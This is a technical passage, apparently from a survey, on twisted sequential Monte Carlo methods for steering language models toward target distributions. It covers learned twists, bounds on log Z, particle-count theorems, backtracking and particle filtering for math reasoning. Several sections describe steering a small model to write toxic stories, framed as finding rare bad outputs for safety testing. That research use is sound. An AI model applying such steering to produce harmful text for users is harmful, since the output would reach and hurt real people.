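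The twist function also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given state onwards, and the soft value of a partial text is

V(s) = (1/β) log Φ*(s)

Taking the logarithm of the recursion for Φ* gives

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ p(token | s) e^(βV(s + token))

This is a soft version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. "Soft" means that V lies between the average and the maximum of those later values. If two endings are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 1, V is 0.51 when β is 0.1 and 0.93 when β is 10. When only the finished text earns a reward, V(s + token) is the soft Q-value of choosing that token after s, so the twist is e^(βQ).

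If the potential is the reward, Φ*(s) is also the ordinary expected reward when the unmodified base model continues from s. Training can therefore use the base model's own completions, as FUDGE does, even though the twist is meant for sampling from a very different distribution.

Zhao and colleagues compare the twist to the critic in reinforcement learning, a network that scores states, and the proposal to the actor, a network that selects actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for fine-tuning language models, trains both networks, but users normally run only the actor afterwards. Liu and colleagues (2023) kept PPO's critic, also called the value network, and used it to guide a tree search over possible texts. For math problems, process reward models, which score partial solutions, can guide an SMC run in the same way.

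Some potentials don't need to be derived from a reward. A yes/no constraint, for example, causes no difficulty in the SMC formulas, but as a reward it would be minus infinity for every text that breaks it, which is awkward to train on. The probabilistic view also led to contrastive learning and SIXO, which have no obvious motivation in terms of rewards.

### Results on two small models

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on two models that were small for the time. TinyStories-33M writes simple children's stories, and GPT-2 Medium is a general model from 2019. One aim was to find rare bad outputs, which developers need for safety testing, so the first task was to make TinyStories write toxic text after "Once upon a time, there was a". They acknowledge that anyone with access to a model's weights could use the technique to produce harmful text.

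In the hardest version of the task, a classifier had to give the story more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one such story, and importance sampling from the base model usually found none. When the program resampled with a learned twist but still drew tokens from the base model, it came close to the target, but only with many particles. Drawing tokens from the twist-induced proposal instead took orders of magnitude fewer particles. Zhao and colleagues judged closeness with upper and lower bounds on log Z.

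With the twist-induced proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt. This follows from the theory, because a good twist in the proposal makes the weights nearly equal. Putting the twist in the proposal also affects how much a person can learn from the log. When the program draws tokens from the base model, the log contains the rejected openings and the scores that led to their rejection. A twist in the proposal makes poor openings unlikely to appear, so most of the selection takes place inside the twist network. The log can record the network's values for each token but not the reasons for them.

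For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the target and single texts drawn from each proposal without resampling, so the figures reflect the quality of the twists rather than the performance of a full SMC run. Two other methods in the comparison train the proposal itself, without a twist. PPO minimises KL(q ‖ g), which mainly penalises producing texts that are improbable under the target. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(g ‖ q), which mainly penalises missing texts that are probable under the target. These divergences can differ greatly. In the two-word example, a sampler that always started with B would have a KL(q ‖ g) of only about 0.1 but an infinite KL(g ‖ q), because it could never produce the texts that start with A.

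In the toxic story task, the potential was the classifier's probability, without a threshold. In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and the potential was a classifier's probability that the text was a one-star review. In the infilling task, TinyStories wrote 15 tokens that had to lead into 10 given ones, and the results are averages over 2,000 endings. Each cell shows KL(q ‖ g), then KL(g ‖ q), and lower is better.

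| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11; 1.07 | 0.55; 0.47 | 23.93; 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52; 1.42 | 0.94; 0.81 | 31.35; 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71; 1.98 | 0.73; 0.59 | 20.34; 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24; 2.00 | 1.01; 0.77 | 60.93; 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09; 1.12 | 0.72; 0.57 | 13.27; 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98; 1.32 | 1.04; 0.87 | 19.37; 14.07 |

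On the reviews, contrastive learning had the lowest KL divergence in both directions. On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(q ‖ g) and contrastive learning the lowest KL(g ‖ q), so each did best on the divergence it minimises during training. DPG was close behind contrastive learning on KL(g ‖ q) and about level with it on KL(q ‖ g). These results suggest that learned twists are competitive, but not clearly better than the alternatives.

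DPG won easily on infilling, where exact positive samples are available. It trains on those samples, while contrastive learning must also approximate negative ones. SIXO beat contrastive learning in both directions by more than the reported error margins, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as comparable on this task. They conclude that DPG may be the better choice when exact samples from the target are available, and contrastive learning when they aren't.

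The KL(g ‖ q) of 0.47 on reviews means that a text from the target is, on geometric average, about 1.6 times as probable under the target as under the proposal. For infilling, the factor is about 130 with DPG and 7,000 with contrastive learning. A few particles could make up for the gap on reviews, but the weights would have to correct the infilling proposals far more.

### Constraints that the base model rarely meets

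Contrastive learning works poorly when the base model hardly ever produces the desired kind of text, because the approximate positive samples are then of low quality. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied this problem with the same story model, opening and toxicity classifier. They raised the classifier's probability to the power β and measured how often rejection sampling accepted a story.

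| β | Acceptance rate | Average toxicity of accepted stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 100% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.913 |

With β = 10, the base model needs about 1,700 attempts for each accepted story. The twist network also has to be small, because the program runs it at every step for every particle. Kim, Nam and Lee used a multilayer perceptron, one of the most basic kinds of neural network, and had difficulty training it to match this target.

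To address this, they move the base model closer to the target in stages. They first train a twist for the original model p₀ in the usual way and generate a set of texts with twisted SMC. They then fine-tune the model on those texts, which gives a new model p₁ that writes toxic stories more often. This step is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own steered output. Next, they train a new twist for p₁ and repeat the process.

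Fine-tuning would normally change the target, since g depends on the base model. To prevent this, the second round uses a modified potential:

Φ₁(x) = p₀(x) Φ(x) / p₁(x)

Multiplying the modified potential by p₁(x) gives p₀(x) Φ(x), so the target is unchanged. Suppose that in the two-word example the fine-tuned model starts with A and B equally often and chooses the second word as before. The modified potential multiplies the score of A texts by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and that of B texts by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The two products are still 0.009 and 0.090, so 91% of the target's texts start with B, as before. But the chance that ten draws from the model include no B falls from 35% to 0.1%, so the next twist can be trained on much better examples.

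Kim, Nam and Lee ran this with 100 particles in training and 50 in testing. Over successive rounds, the stories' toxicity and variety moved closer to those of exact samples from the target. The stories also combined toxicity and variety better than those from DPO and GRPO, two methods that fine-tune the model directly. After later rounds, SMC needed fewer particles to reach a similar level of toxicity.

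The KL divergence from the target to the twist-induced proposal is less encouraging. It fell from 7.971 to 7.030 after one round, but only to 7.016 after two. A divergence of 7 means a typical target text is still about 1,100 times less probable under the proposal than under the target. Average toxicity and variety can improve despite this gap, because a sampler can match the target on both while missing many of its texts.

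The potential has obvious flaws because the classifier often reacts to single words. It gave a score of 0.96 to a story about "a fat, little pig" that loved to eat, and 0.94 to one about a cat called Pinky who sprayed water with her tail. This doesn't matter for the experiment, because the classifier defines the target. But a user who wanted harmful output would get many harmless stories, and a better twist would only find those stories faster.

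Self-distillation also loses some of the appeal of SMC steering, because the user has to fine-tune the model and train a twist in every round, then repeat the whole process for each new constraint. Kim, Nam and Lee leave it to future work to shorten this process and apply it to modern large models.

### Work since then

Research in 2026 has extended the idea to other kinds of generator. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* uses a contrastive method to train a network that predicts the optimal twist at each stage of a diffusion model. The proposal can be either the original model or a fine-tuned one, and the network saves the most time when the reward takes a lot of computation to evaluate.

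*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) aims at the same reward-weighted target without using particles. It adjusts the network's activations just before they become next-token probabilities, searching for the adjustments that minimise KL(q ‖ g), the divergence of the output from the target. PPO minimises the divergence in the same direction, so both methods only weakly penalise leaving out part of the target. Without particles, the method also has no weights to correct steering errors.

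Learned twists are still far from routine for ordinary left-to-right language models. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) tests whether a model's more probable answers are also more often correct. It uses an existing SMC method for some of its sampling and lists learned twist functions among the improvements still to be tried.

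## How the accuracy of a run is measured, and how many particles it needs

The KL divergences that compared the trained twists in the previous section all depend on log Z. If a sampler gives each text x a known probability q(x), then

KL(q ‖ g) = (average of log [q(x) / (p(x) Φ(x))] over q) + log Z

KL(g ‖ q) = (average of log [p(x) Φ(x) / q(x)] over g) − log Z

A program can compute the bracketed ratios for any text, but it has to estimate log Z. For a text returned by an SMC run, q(x) is also intractable, because it is a sum over all the populations that could have produced the text. Zhao and colleagues handle both problems by bounding log Z from below and above.

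### Bounding log Z from both sides

An SMC run's estimate of Z is unbiased, but the logarithm of that estimate is on average less than log Z. This is because an estimate that is too low reduces the logarithm more than an estimate that is too high by the same amount increases it. For example, if half of the runs estimate 0.5 Z and the other half 1.5 Z, the logarithms average log Z − 0.14. The average log estimate over many runs is therefore a lower bound on log Z.

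The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target. One particle must follow this sample token by token, and every resampling step keeps at least one copy of that particle and can add more. The other N − 1 particles draw their tokens from the proposal. On average, the log estimate from such runs is at least log Z. The exact samples can come from rejection sampling or, in infilling, from texts generated by the base model. Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea from bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse and colleagues developed in 2015 and 2016.

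In the two-word example, with masking as the proposal, the bounds are:

| Particles | Lower bound on log Z | True log Z | Upper bound on log Z | Corresponding range for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.91 | −2.31 | −1.93 | 0.054 to 0.146 |
| 100 | −2.35 | −2.31 | −2.28 | 0.095 to 0.103 |

The distance from each bound to log Z is a KL divergence between ordinary runs and planted runs, counting every token and every resampling choice. The returned text is only part of a run, and ignoring the rest can't increase a KL divergence. So if q now stands for the distribution of returned texts, KL(q ‖ g) is at most the distance from the lower bound to log Z, and KL(g ‖ q) is at most the distance from log Z to the upper bound. With ten particles these distances are 0.60 and 0.39, while the actual divergences are 0.33 and 0.24. A narrow gap between the bounds guarantees that the output is close to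 the target, though the output can also be close when the gap is wide.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that a single exact sample is enough to compute the upper bound, but the inequality holds only on average over all the exact samples that could have been drawn. In the two-word example, 9% of exact samples start with A, and ten-particle runs with one of these planted have an average log estimate of −3.03, well below the true value. Averaging over several exact samples is safer.

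The bounds are most informative for rare texts, such as the toxic stories in Zhao and colleagues' hardest test. When a program draws whole stories from the base model, each qualifying story has weight 1 and every other story has weight 0. Suppose one story in 200,000 qualifies. A run with 1,000 particles will usually contain none, so its estimate of Z is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. If an exact sample is planted among the particles, the estimate will nearly always be one in 1,000, which is 200 times too high.

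For this reason, importance sampling from the base model generally gave no useful lower bound in the experiment. Learned twists closed the gap between the bounds, and needed far fewer particles to do so when they also guided the choice of tokens.

### A bad run with normal diagnostics

Without an exact sample, a user can judge a run only by its weights and its estimate of Z. Suppose the twist for A in the two-word example has its correct value of 0.01, but the twist for B is 0.001 instead of 0.9. This twist favours A by ten to one, as the badly trained twist in the previous section did, so the twist-induced proposal again misses B in about 90% of ten-particle runs. The table compares one of these runs with one that uses the optimal twist.

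| | Optimal twist | Wrong twist, no B drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Valid texts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weights | All 0.099 | All 0.0091 |
| Effective sample size | 10 | 10 |
| Estimate of Z | 0.099 | 0.0091 |
| Texts that start with B | 9 on average | 0 |

The last two rows differ, but a user would have to know their correct values to notice a problem, and would then have little need for the run. Repeating the run helps only sometimes. In a third of cases, ten runs will all miss B and give the same wrong estimate. If one of them draws a B, its estimate jumps to 0.83 or more, and a jump that large is a good reason to distrust the twist.

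Planting an exact sample in a run usually exposes the problem immediately. The sample starts with B 91% of the time, and when it does, the estimate rises to at least 0.83, about ninety times the estimate from most ordinary runs. Averaged over many runs, the bounds on log Z are −4.22 and −0.50, a gap of 3.7.

Here the user could also draw 100 texts from the base model and find that about ten meet the constraint, whereas the SMC estimate implies that about one would. This check fails when only one in a million of the base model's texts meets the constraint. Exact samples are also hardest to get in such cases, where users most need SMC.

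### How many particles guarantee a given error

With a theorem, one can calculate before a run how many particles are enough. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves one for SMC that draws from the base model, resamples after every step and uses the true potential at the end. Its measure of error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts, and ranges from 0 to 1. In the two-word example, ten-particle runs with masking return a B text 61% of the time instead of 91%, so their error is 0.30.

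The theorem depends on two quantities. The first, action-level coverage, limits how much more probable any next step is under the target than under the base model:

g(step | s) / p(step | s) ≤ C for every partial text s and every next step

This ratio also equals Φ*(s + step) / Φ*(s), the factor by which the step changes the text's prospects. In the two-word example, B is about nine times as probable under the target as under the base model. But C is 100, because the valid second word after A has probability 1 under the target and 0.01 under the base model.

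The second quantity measures the error of the twist. It is the chi-squared divergence between the target's distribution of openings after h steps and the distribution that the twist aims for:

D_h = (average of ψ/Φ* over g) × (average of Φ*/ψ over g) − 1

D_h is zero if ψ is the optimal twist or any constant multiple of it. After the first word of the example, D_h is 7.3 for a twist that is always 1, and 74 for the wrong twist with B at 0.001. Because D_h averages over the target, a twist can be badly wrong about a few unimportant openings without making D_h large.

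For a text of H steps and N particles, the theorem states that

error ≤ √(C/N) × (H + √D₁ + √D₂ + … + √D_(H−1))

Suppose a text has 20 steps, C is 2 and the twist is perfect, so that every D_h is zero. The bound is then 20 × √(2/N), and reducing it to 0.1 takes 80,000 particles. With 40 steps it takes 320,000. Most of the experiments described so far used between 5 and 100 particles.

These numbers are worst-case guarantees that cover every model and potential with the same C and D_h, so a typical run may need fewer than 80,000 particles. For 32 particles, the formula gives an error of at most 5, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

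The slack comes mainly from the second part of the proof. In the first part, Golowich and colleagues show that the error is at most the average distance between the estimate of Z and its true value, divided by 2Z. This bound can be very tight. With ten particles and masking in the two-word example, it is 0.31, and the actual error is 0.30. In the second part, they follow the estimate through the run. Each step adds a random error that shrinks like 1/√N, and the proof adds up the sizes of these errors as though none of them cancelled out.

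Many earlier proofs required the twist to be accurate for every possible partial text, or relied on controlling the variance of the estimates of Z. Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which that variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though C is 2 and no D_h exceeds 2. A proof that relied on the variance would require exponentially many particles in this case, while the new bound grows only polynomially.

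D_h can also become infinite, for example when a twist is almost zero for a few openings that matter. A second version of the theorem covers this case by introducing a factor M. An opening counts as lost if the twist makes it at least M times less probable than it is under the target. The error is then at most H × √(MC/N) plus the share of the target lost at each step. Adding particles reduces the first term but not the second, unless M also grows.

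### Why a perfect twist isn't enough

Golowich and colleagues also prove that ordinary SMC needs more particles for longer texts, even with a perfect twist. In their example, the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and each 1 doubles the text's score. Each digit in the target distribution is therefore a 1 with probability 2/3. SMC draws each digit from the base model, then resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, 2 for a new 1 and 1 for a new 0.

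With one particle, resampling has no effect, so half of the digits are 1s. With ten particles, the share is 65.1%, still slightly below 66.7%. It falls short because each particle's chance of survival depends on the total weight of the population. When many particles draw a 1, that total is higher, so each of them is less likely to survive.

In a text of 100 digits, a shortfall of one or two 1s is impossible to notice. In 10,000 digits, the shortfall is about 150, more than three times the normal random variation of 47. The shortfall grows in proportion to H, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √H, so N has to grow at least as fast as √H to keep the error small. The upper bound on the required N grows as H², and nobody knows where the true requirement lies between the two.

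Another theorem covers a wider class of "myopic" methods, which choose the particles to keep at each step without using the twist's values for later steps. Even if C is 2 and the twist is always within a factor of about 20 of the truth, no such method can work for every long text with fewer than log H / (4 log log H) particles. The proof uses a twist whose values don't distinguish good choices from bad ones until several steps later. By then the method has either put all its particles on one option or divided them between the options, leaving fewer for the same problem inside each branch. The formula grows extremely slowly and gives only about 1.3 particles for a million steps. The theorem matters because it shows that no fixed number of particles is enough for texts of every length.

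### Rejecting particles and whole runs

The competition between particles is avoidable. Golowich and colleagues propose a variant that fills each new population by rejection sampling:

1. Pick a particle s at random from the current population and extend it by one step from the base model.
2. Accept the result with probability ψ(s + step) / (R × ψ(s)), where R is at least as large as the ratio ψ(s + step) / ψ(s) can ever be.
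3. Repeat until the new population has N particles.

Whether a particle is accepted now depends only on that particle. The error is at most the sum of the √D_h, divided by √N, without the separate term H. If the twist is perfect, a single particle gives an exact sample. With 20 steps and C = 2, that particle takes about 40 draws from the base model, whereas 80,000 particles in ordinary SMC take 1.6 million. If every D_h is 0.01, 400 particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1, while ordinary SMC needs about 96,000.

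The program can also improve accuracy by rejecting whole runs. Runs that miss an important part of the target tend to underestimate Z, so the program accepts each run with a probability proportional to its estimate of Z. In the two-word example with ten particles and masking, suppose the acceptance probability is the estimate divided by 2Z, capped at 1. The program then accepts slightly less than half of the runs, and the share of returned texts that start with B rises from 61% to 90%, compared with 91% in the target.

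If the twist is always within a known factor of the true value, the number of particles this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The program needs that factor to set the acceptance probability because it doesn't know Z. A user who trusted the wrong twist's estimate of 0.0091 would divide by 0.018 and still accept half of the runs that contain no B.

### Going back to delete tokens

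A run can also recover from a bad twist by deleting tokens. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) developed VGB, which does this and works on one text at a time. They designed it because small errors accumulate when a program draws each token from the twist-induced proposal and never reconsiders it.

In one of their examples, a base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a constraint forbids c. The twist is correct except that it overrates texts that end in a. If it does so by 10%, the output has 52.4% a's instead of 50%, a difference that becomes unmistakable over thousands of letters. In another example, each 1 in a string of binary digits multiplies the score by e, but the twist takes each digit into account one step late. It therefore can't help choose the current digit, and half of the digits are 1s instead of 73%. If the program could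 go back, it could still use the late information to reconsider the previous digit.

At each move, VGB either adds a token to the current text s or deletes the last one. It chooses among these options in proportion to the following numbers:

- for each possible next token, p(token | s) × ψ(s + token)
- for deleting the last token, ψ(s)

The method stays where it is half of the time, which the proof requires. It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for approximate counting.

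In the long run, the walk visits each finished text in proportion to p(x) Φ(x), even if the twist is wrong about unfinished texts. In the two-word example with the wrong twist, the walk moves from the empty text to B only 1.1% of the time. After A, adding the valid second word and deleting A are equally likely, since both have relative probability 0.01. After B, adding a valid second word has relative probability 0.9 and deleting B has 0.001, so the walk visits finished texts about 900 times before it leaves the B branch. These long stays exactly make up for the rare entries, and 91% of the walk's visits to finished texts are to texts that start with B.

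The walk takes about 360 moves on average to first reach B, not counting steps where it stays put. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the twist is always within a fixed factor of the truth, the number of moves needed grows roughly as H². After that many moves, the walk may be at an unfinished text. Rerunning it until it ends on a finished one raises the total to about H³, though a known modification brings this back to H².

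In the paper's experiments, the walk stops at the first finished text, which saves time but loses the guarantee. The paper acknowledges that this can bias the output. In the example with the wrong twist, only 2% of the first finished texts would start with B, because the walk would stop before making its long stays.

VGB still did fairly well in practice. In one task, a model completed strings of brackets whose openings were unlike its training data. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with best-of-N and rejection sampling applied block by block, trying many combinations of block length and number of candidates. None of these settings produced completions that were both more accurate and more varied than VGB's. In another task, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of test-case lengths better than token-by-token sampling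 did, with an error of 70 against 92, but it did not match the distribution of data types any better. These gains mostly came with extra computation.

Golowich and colleagues found that backtracking is closely related to SMC. They prove that VGB visits the same collection of partial texts as a particle method in which each particle independently has a random number of children. For a partial text s, the average number of children is

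Σ p(token | s) ψ(s + token) / ψ(s)

which is also the incremental weight under the twist-induced proposal. In the example, a particle at A has one child on average and a particle at B has 900. The walk's many returns to B do the same work as a sudden growth in the number of particles there. Ordinary SMC can't grow in this way because N is fixed, but it can extend all its particles in parallel and finish in H rounds, whereas VGB has to make its moves one after another.

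### Tests on stories and mathematics

To test their theorem, Golowich and colleagues needed to know SMC's actual error, so they chose a task where exact sampling is easy. The base model is a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with one prompt, and the target is the same model with another prompt. The optimal twist is then the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two prompts, and the researchers can make it worse by a controlled amount. They decided against the bounds on log Z, partly because those only limit the KL divergence and partly because a few dozen particles were too few to bring the output very close to the target.

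In one experiment, both prompts asked for the same story, such as a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom. The researchers distorted the twist to favour a particular style, such as a news article, early in the text, and the distortion faded towards the end. They ran SMC with 32 particles on texts of 64 tokens for 50 styles. They measured the error by comparing the average log probabilities of SMC's tokens with those of exact samples. This is a weaker test than total variation distance, because two different distributions could have the same averages.

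The error was larger for less accurate twists, with a correlation of 0.81. In a second experiment, the twist was perfect and the target prompt varied. SMC did worse when the target was further from the base model, as the coverage term predicts. Both comparisons used KL divergences because the quantities in the theorem were too hard to estimate. With 2 to 128 particles, SMC was consistently closer to the target than best-of-N or importance sampling with the same twist. The theorem is therefore right about what affects the error, but its numbers are far too pessimistic. SMC made good use of the twist even though the chi-squared divergences in these experiments were much larger than the number of particles.

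The mathematics experiments used a Qwen2.5 base model with about one billion parameters and a potential of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal twist is then the probability that the base model will reach a correct answer from a partial solution. The researchers used a seven-billion-parameter process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to estimate this probability. Its scores were unreliable in the middle of a sentence or formula, so they resampled after blocks of text and cut each block at the last full stop, line break or similar mark. Blocks were up to 64 tokens long on Math500 and 128 on the harder AIME problems.

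One study compared SMC with 32 particles to best-of-32, running each method 100 times on every problem. In both methods, the process reward model chose the final answer from the finished solutions. Earlier comparisons had reported benchmark averages, which could hide many problems where SMC lowers accuracy. In this study, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of Math500 problems, and strictly more accurate on most. Results were similar on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

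The researchers then tested whether a more accurate twist led to more correct answers. On ten Math500 problems, they made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter and estimated the chi-squared divergence for each setting. This time they picked the final solution at random from the population. A larger divergence, which means a worse twist according to the theorem, often came with higher accuracy.

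Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also lose some of the right ones. Suppose a problem can be solved by two methods, and the base model's correct solutions are split equally between them. A sampler that uses only the first method always gets the right answer, but its total variation distance from the target is 0.5. A sampler that matches the target except for giving a wrong answer 10% of the time has a distance of 0.1. The first sampler is better for someone who only needs the answer, though someone who wants varied solutions might prefer the second.

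The result means that bounds on log Z, however tight, can't rank SMC settings by how many problems they will solve. The experiment only rescaled the scores of one reward model on ten problems, so it doesn't show that a better-trained reward model would be useless.

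## Particle filtering over reasoning steps and hypotheses

In Golowich and colleagues' mathematics experiments, each particle was a partial solution written in words, and a process reward model served as the twist. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) started from voting and arrived at a similar method. In majority voting, a model writes many solutions to a problem and the program returns the most common final answer. In weighted voting, a verifier (a network trained to judge solutions) scores each solution, and the program returns the answer with the highest total score.

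Feng and colleagues point out that weighted voting is a form of importance sampling. The base model is the proposal, the verifier's scores are the weights, and each answer's share of the total weight estimates its probability under the target distribution. Like best-of-N, weighted voting scores only finished texts.

The target distribution is the base model's distribution over solutions, restricted to those with the correct final answer, so Φ*(s) is again the base model's chance of reaching that answer from a partial solution s.

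### Learning the value of a step from final answers

Process reward models usually learn from labels on individual steps, which are written by people or estimated by a program from many extra completions. Feng and colleagues needed only the final answers. For each training problem, the base model wrote dozens of solutions and a program checked their answers. The researchers skipped problems where the solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

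They then trained a value network on these solutions with Zhao and colleagues' contrastive method. The correct solutions were the positive samples, and the negative samples came from the whole set, weighted by the network's current values. A step more common in correct solutions than in the whole set gets a higher value, although nobody has judged the step itself. The method needs known answers during training, but on a new problem it uses the network's estimate for the finished solution instead.

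Labels that mark whether a step is correct contain less information than Φ*. Feng and colleagues define a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, so the label shows only whether Φ* is above zero. Token masking uses the same yes/no information. In the two-word example, where a valid text follows A 1% of the time and B 90% of the time, both A and B would count as correct. When Feng and colleagues used predicted step correctness as the incremental weight, resampling did not improve the results.

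They also changed the twist. Φ* works best when it also guides the proposal, which isn't feasible for steps of many tokens, so Feng and colleagues draw steps from the base model. They prove that the twist that minimises the variance of the next weight is then

ψ(s) = √Φ*(s)

Suppose 100 particles draw both words of the two-word example from the base model, with resampling after the first. With Φ* as the twist, about 91 particles start with B after resampling and 9 with A. An A text is valid in about one run in eleven, and it then outweighs all the B texts together. With the square root of Φ* as the twist, about 51 particles start with B and 49 with A. A valid A text appears in 39% of runs, with about a fifth of the B texts' total weight, so the results vary less from run to run. On competition mathematics, the square root of the value also gave more correct answers than the value itself.

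### Results with 240 solutions

Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned the base models, Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on worked solutions. Each voting method used 240 solutions per problem. SMC ran in batches of 40 particles, with no resampling in the first 50 tokens and at most five resampling steps after that. Each cell shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K (school mathematics), then on MATH500 (competition mathematics).

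| Method | Llemma-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, most probable token at each step | 38.2; 19.4 | 61.2; 30.8 |
| Majority vote | 72.5; 41.2 | 86.4; 52.8 |
| Vote weighted by a verifier of finished solutions | 78.7; 43.0 | 86.6; 55.0 |
| Best weighted vote without SMC | 79.2; 43.6 | 89.5; 55.2 |
| SMC, majority vote | 78.1; 44.2 | 89.5; 55.6 |
| SMC, weighted vote | 80.4; 46.4 | 91.7; 60.8 |

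When the final answer is chosen by majority vote, resampling raises the MATH500 score by about three points for both models. Weighting the final vote adds another two points for Llemma and five for DeepSeek. The full method scores between 1.2 and 5.6 points higher than the best weighted vote without SMC.

Feng and colleagues used weighted voting as their baseline because it usually does better than best-of-N. They also tested a stepwise best-of-40, which keeps only the partial solution with the highest value and copies it 40 times, and a beam search over steps. Both used the same value network as SMC but solved fewer problems. The researchers attribute this to the network's mistakes, since random resampling sometimes keeps a good solution that the network has underrated.

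### Using an existing reward model

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, use the same argument for sampling, but without any training. They treat the score that a process reward model gives each step as the probability that the step is acceptable. The reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Golowich and colleagues also used. The target is the base model's distribution conditioned on every step being acceptable. After each step, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the new score and resamples. When all the solutions are complete, it returns the one the reward model scores highest.

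Each method in the table generates 32 solutions, and all except majority voting use the same reward model. Each cell shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved, then the number solved out of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.0; 2 | 79.6; 6 | 84.0; 4 |
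| Best-of-N | 67.8; 1 | 81.8; 4 | 82.6; 5 |
| Beam search | 76.2; 5 | 83.0; 4 | 86.9; 7 |
| Particle filtering | 79.3; 6 | 84.6; 7 | 87.7; 10 |

On MATH500, particle filtering beats best-of-N by 3 to 12 points and majority voting by 4 to 18. Its lead over beam search is smaller, at about four problems out of 500 for the largest model. In Golowich and colleagues' problem-by-problem comparison, SMC also does better than best-of-32.

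According to the abstract, the 7B model reaches "o1 level accuracy" with 32 particles. The MATH500 results support this claim, as OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) scored 87.0%, but o1-preview solved more AIME problems than the 7B model (12 to 10). The smallest model beat GPT-4o on MATH500 (79.3% to 76.2%), but it relied on a reward model with more than four times as many parameters as its own.

The method also worked outside mathematics, although the reward model was trained mainly on mathematical solutions. With Llama 3.1 8B, particle filtering outscored best-of-N by 84.2% to 80.9% on chemistry word problems and by 70.3% to 68.0% on questions about financial documents.

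Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering on a DeepSeek model solved 75.4% of MATH500 with 128 solutions, 14.6 points more than Feng and colleagues' method. The comparison doesn't show which sampling method is better, because Feng and colleagues used their own fine-tuned version of the model and trained a value network from final answers, while Puri and colleagues used a stronger, ready-made reward model.

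### How closely particle filtering follows its target

Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions. If the reward model gives every step 0.8, a five-step solution has a weight of 0.33 and a ten-step solution 0.11. Feng and colleagues avoid this by dividing each new value by the previous one, so that intermediate values cancel. When they tried multiplying values instead, accuracy was consistently poor. Puri and colleagues also tested alternatives to the product, and scoring the whole partial answer at once improved most as the number of particles grew.

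The published algorithm also, unusually, draws particles in proportion to e^w rather than their weights w when resampling. With weights of 0.9 and 0.01, ordinary resampling picks the better particle 99% of the time, while this version picks it 71% of the time. Weak candidates survive longer, which may help when the reward model is unreliable, but the population no longer approximates the stated target unless the weights correct for the change.

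Puri and colleagues state a theorem that the weighted share of correct answers in a run is an unbiased estimate of the target's accuracy. Ordinary SMC doesn't guarantee this with a finite number of particles. As the two-word example showed, its estimate of Z is unbiased, but the weighted shares within a run aren't.

Random resampling doesn't fully protect a run from a bad reward model either. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that process reward models are often overconfident early in a solution. Particle filtering then keeps the starts that scored well and drops others that might have led to correct solutions. A more accurate reward model may not solve this by itself, since Golowich and colleagues found that better value estimates don't necessarily raise accuracy.

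### Sampling without a reward model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use only the base model's own probabilities. Their target is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each full text to a power α and rescales:

g(x) = p(x)^α / Z

This fits the general form of a target distribution, with p(x)^(α−1) as the potential. When α is 4, a text that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable under g. The idea comes from evidence that reinforcement learning mostly shifts a model toward solutions that are already probable under the base model. If so, sampling from a sharpened base model might achieve much of the same improvement without training.

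Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens a model, but it sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Suppose a model starts with C 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, and starts with D 60% of the time and continues in one of two equally likely ways. The three full texts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With α = 4, the results are:

| First word | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
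|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| D | 60% | 84% | 39% |

Low temperature favours D, the more probable first word, while the power distribution favours C because it leads to the most probable full text. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution therefore helps with reasoning, where a probable next step may lead only to many mediocre solutions.

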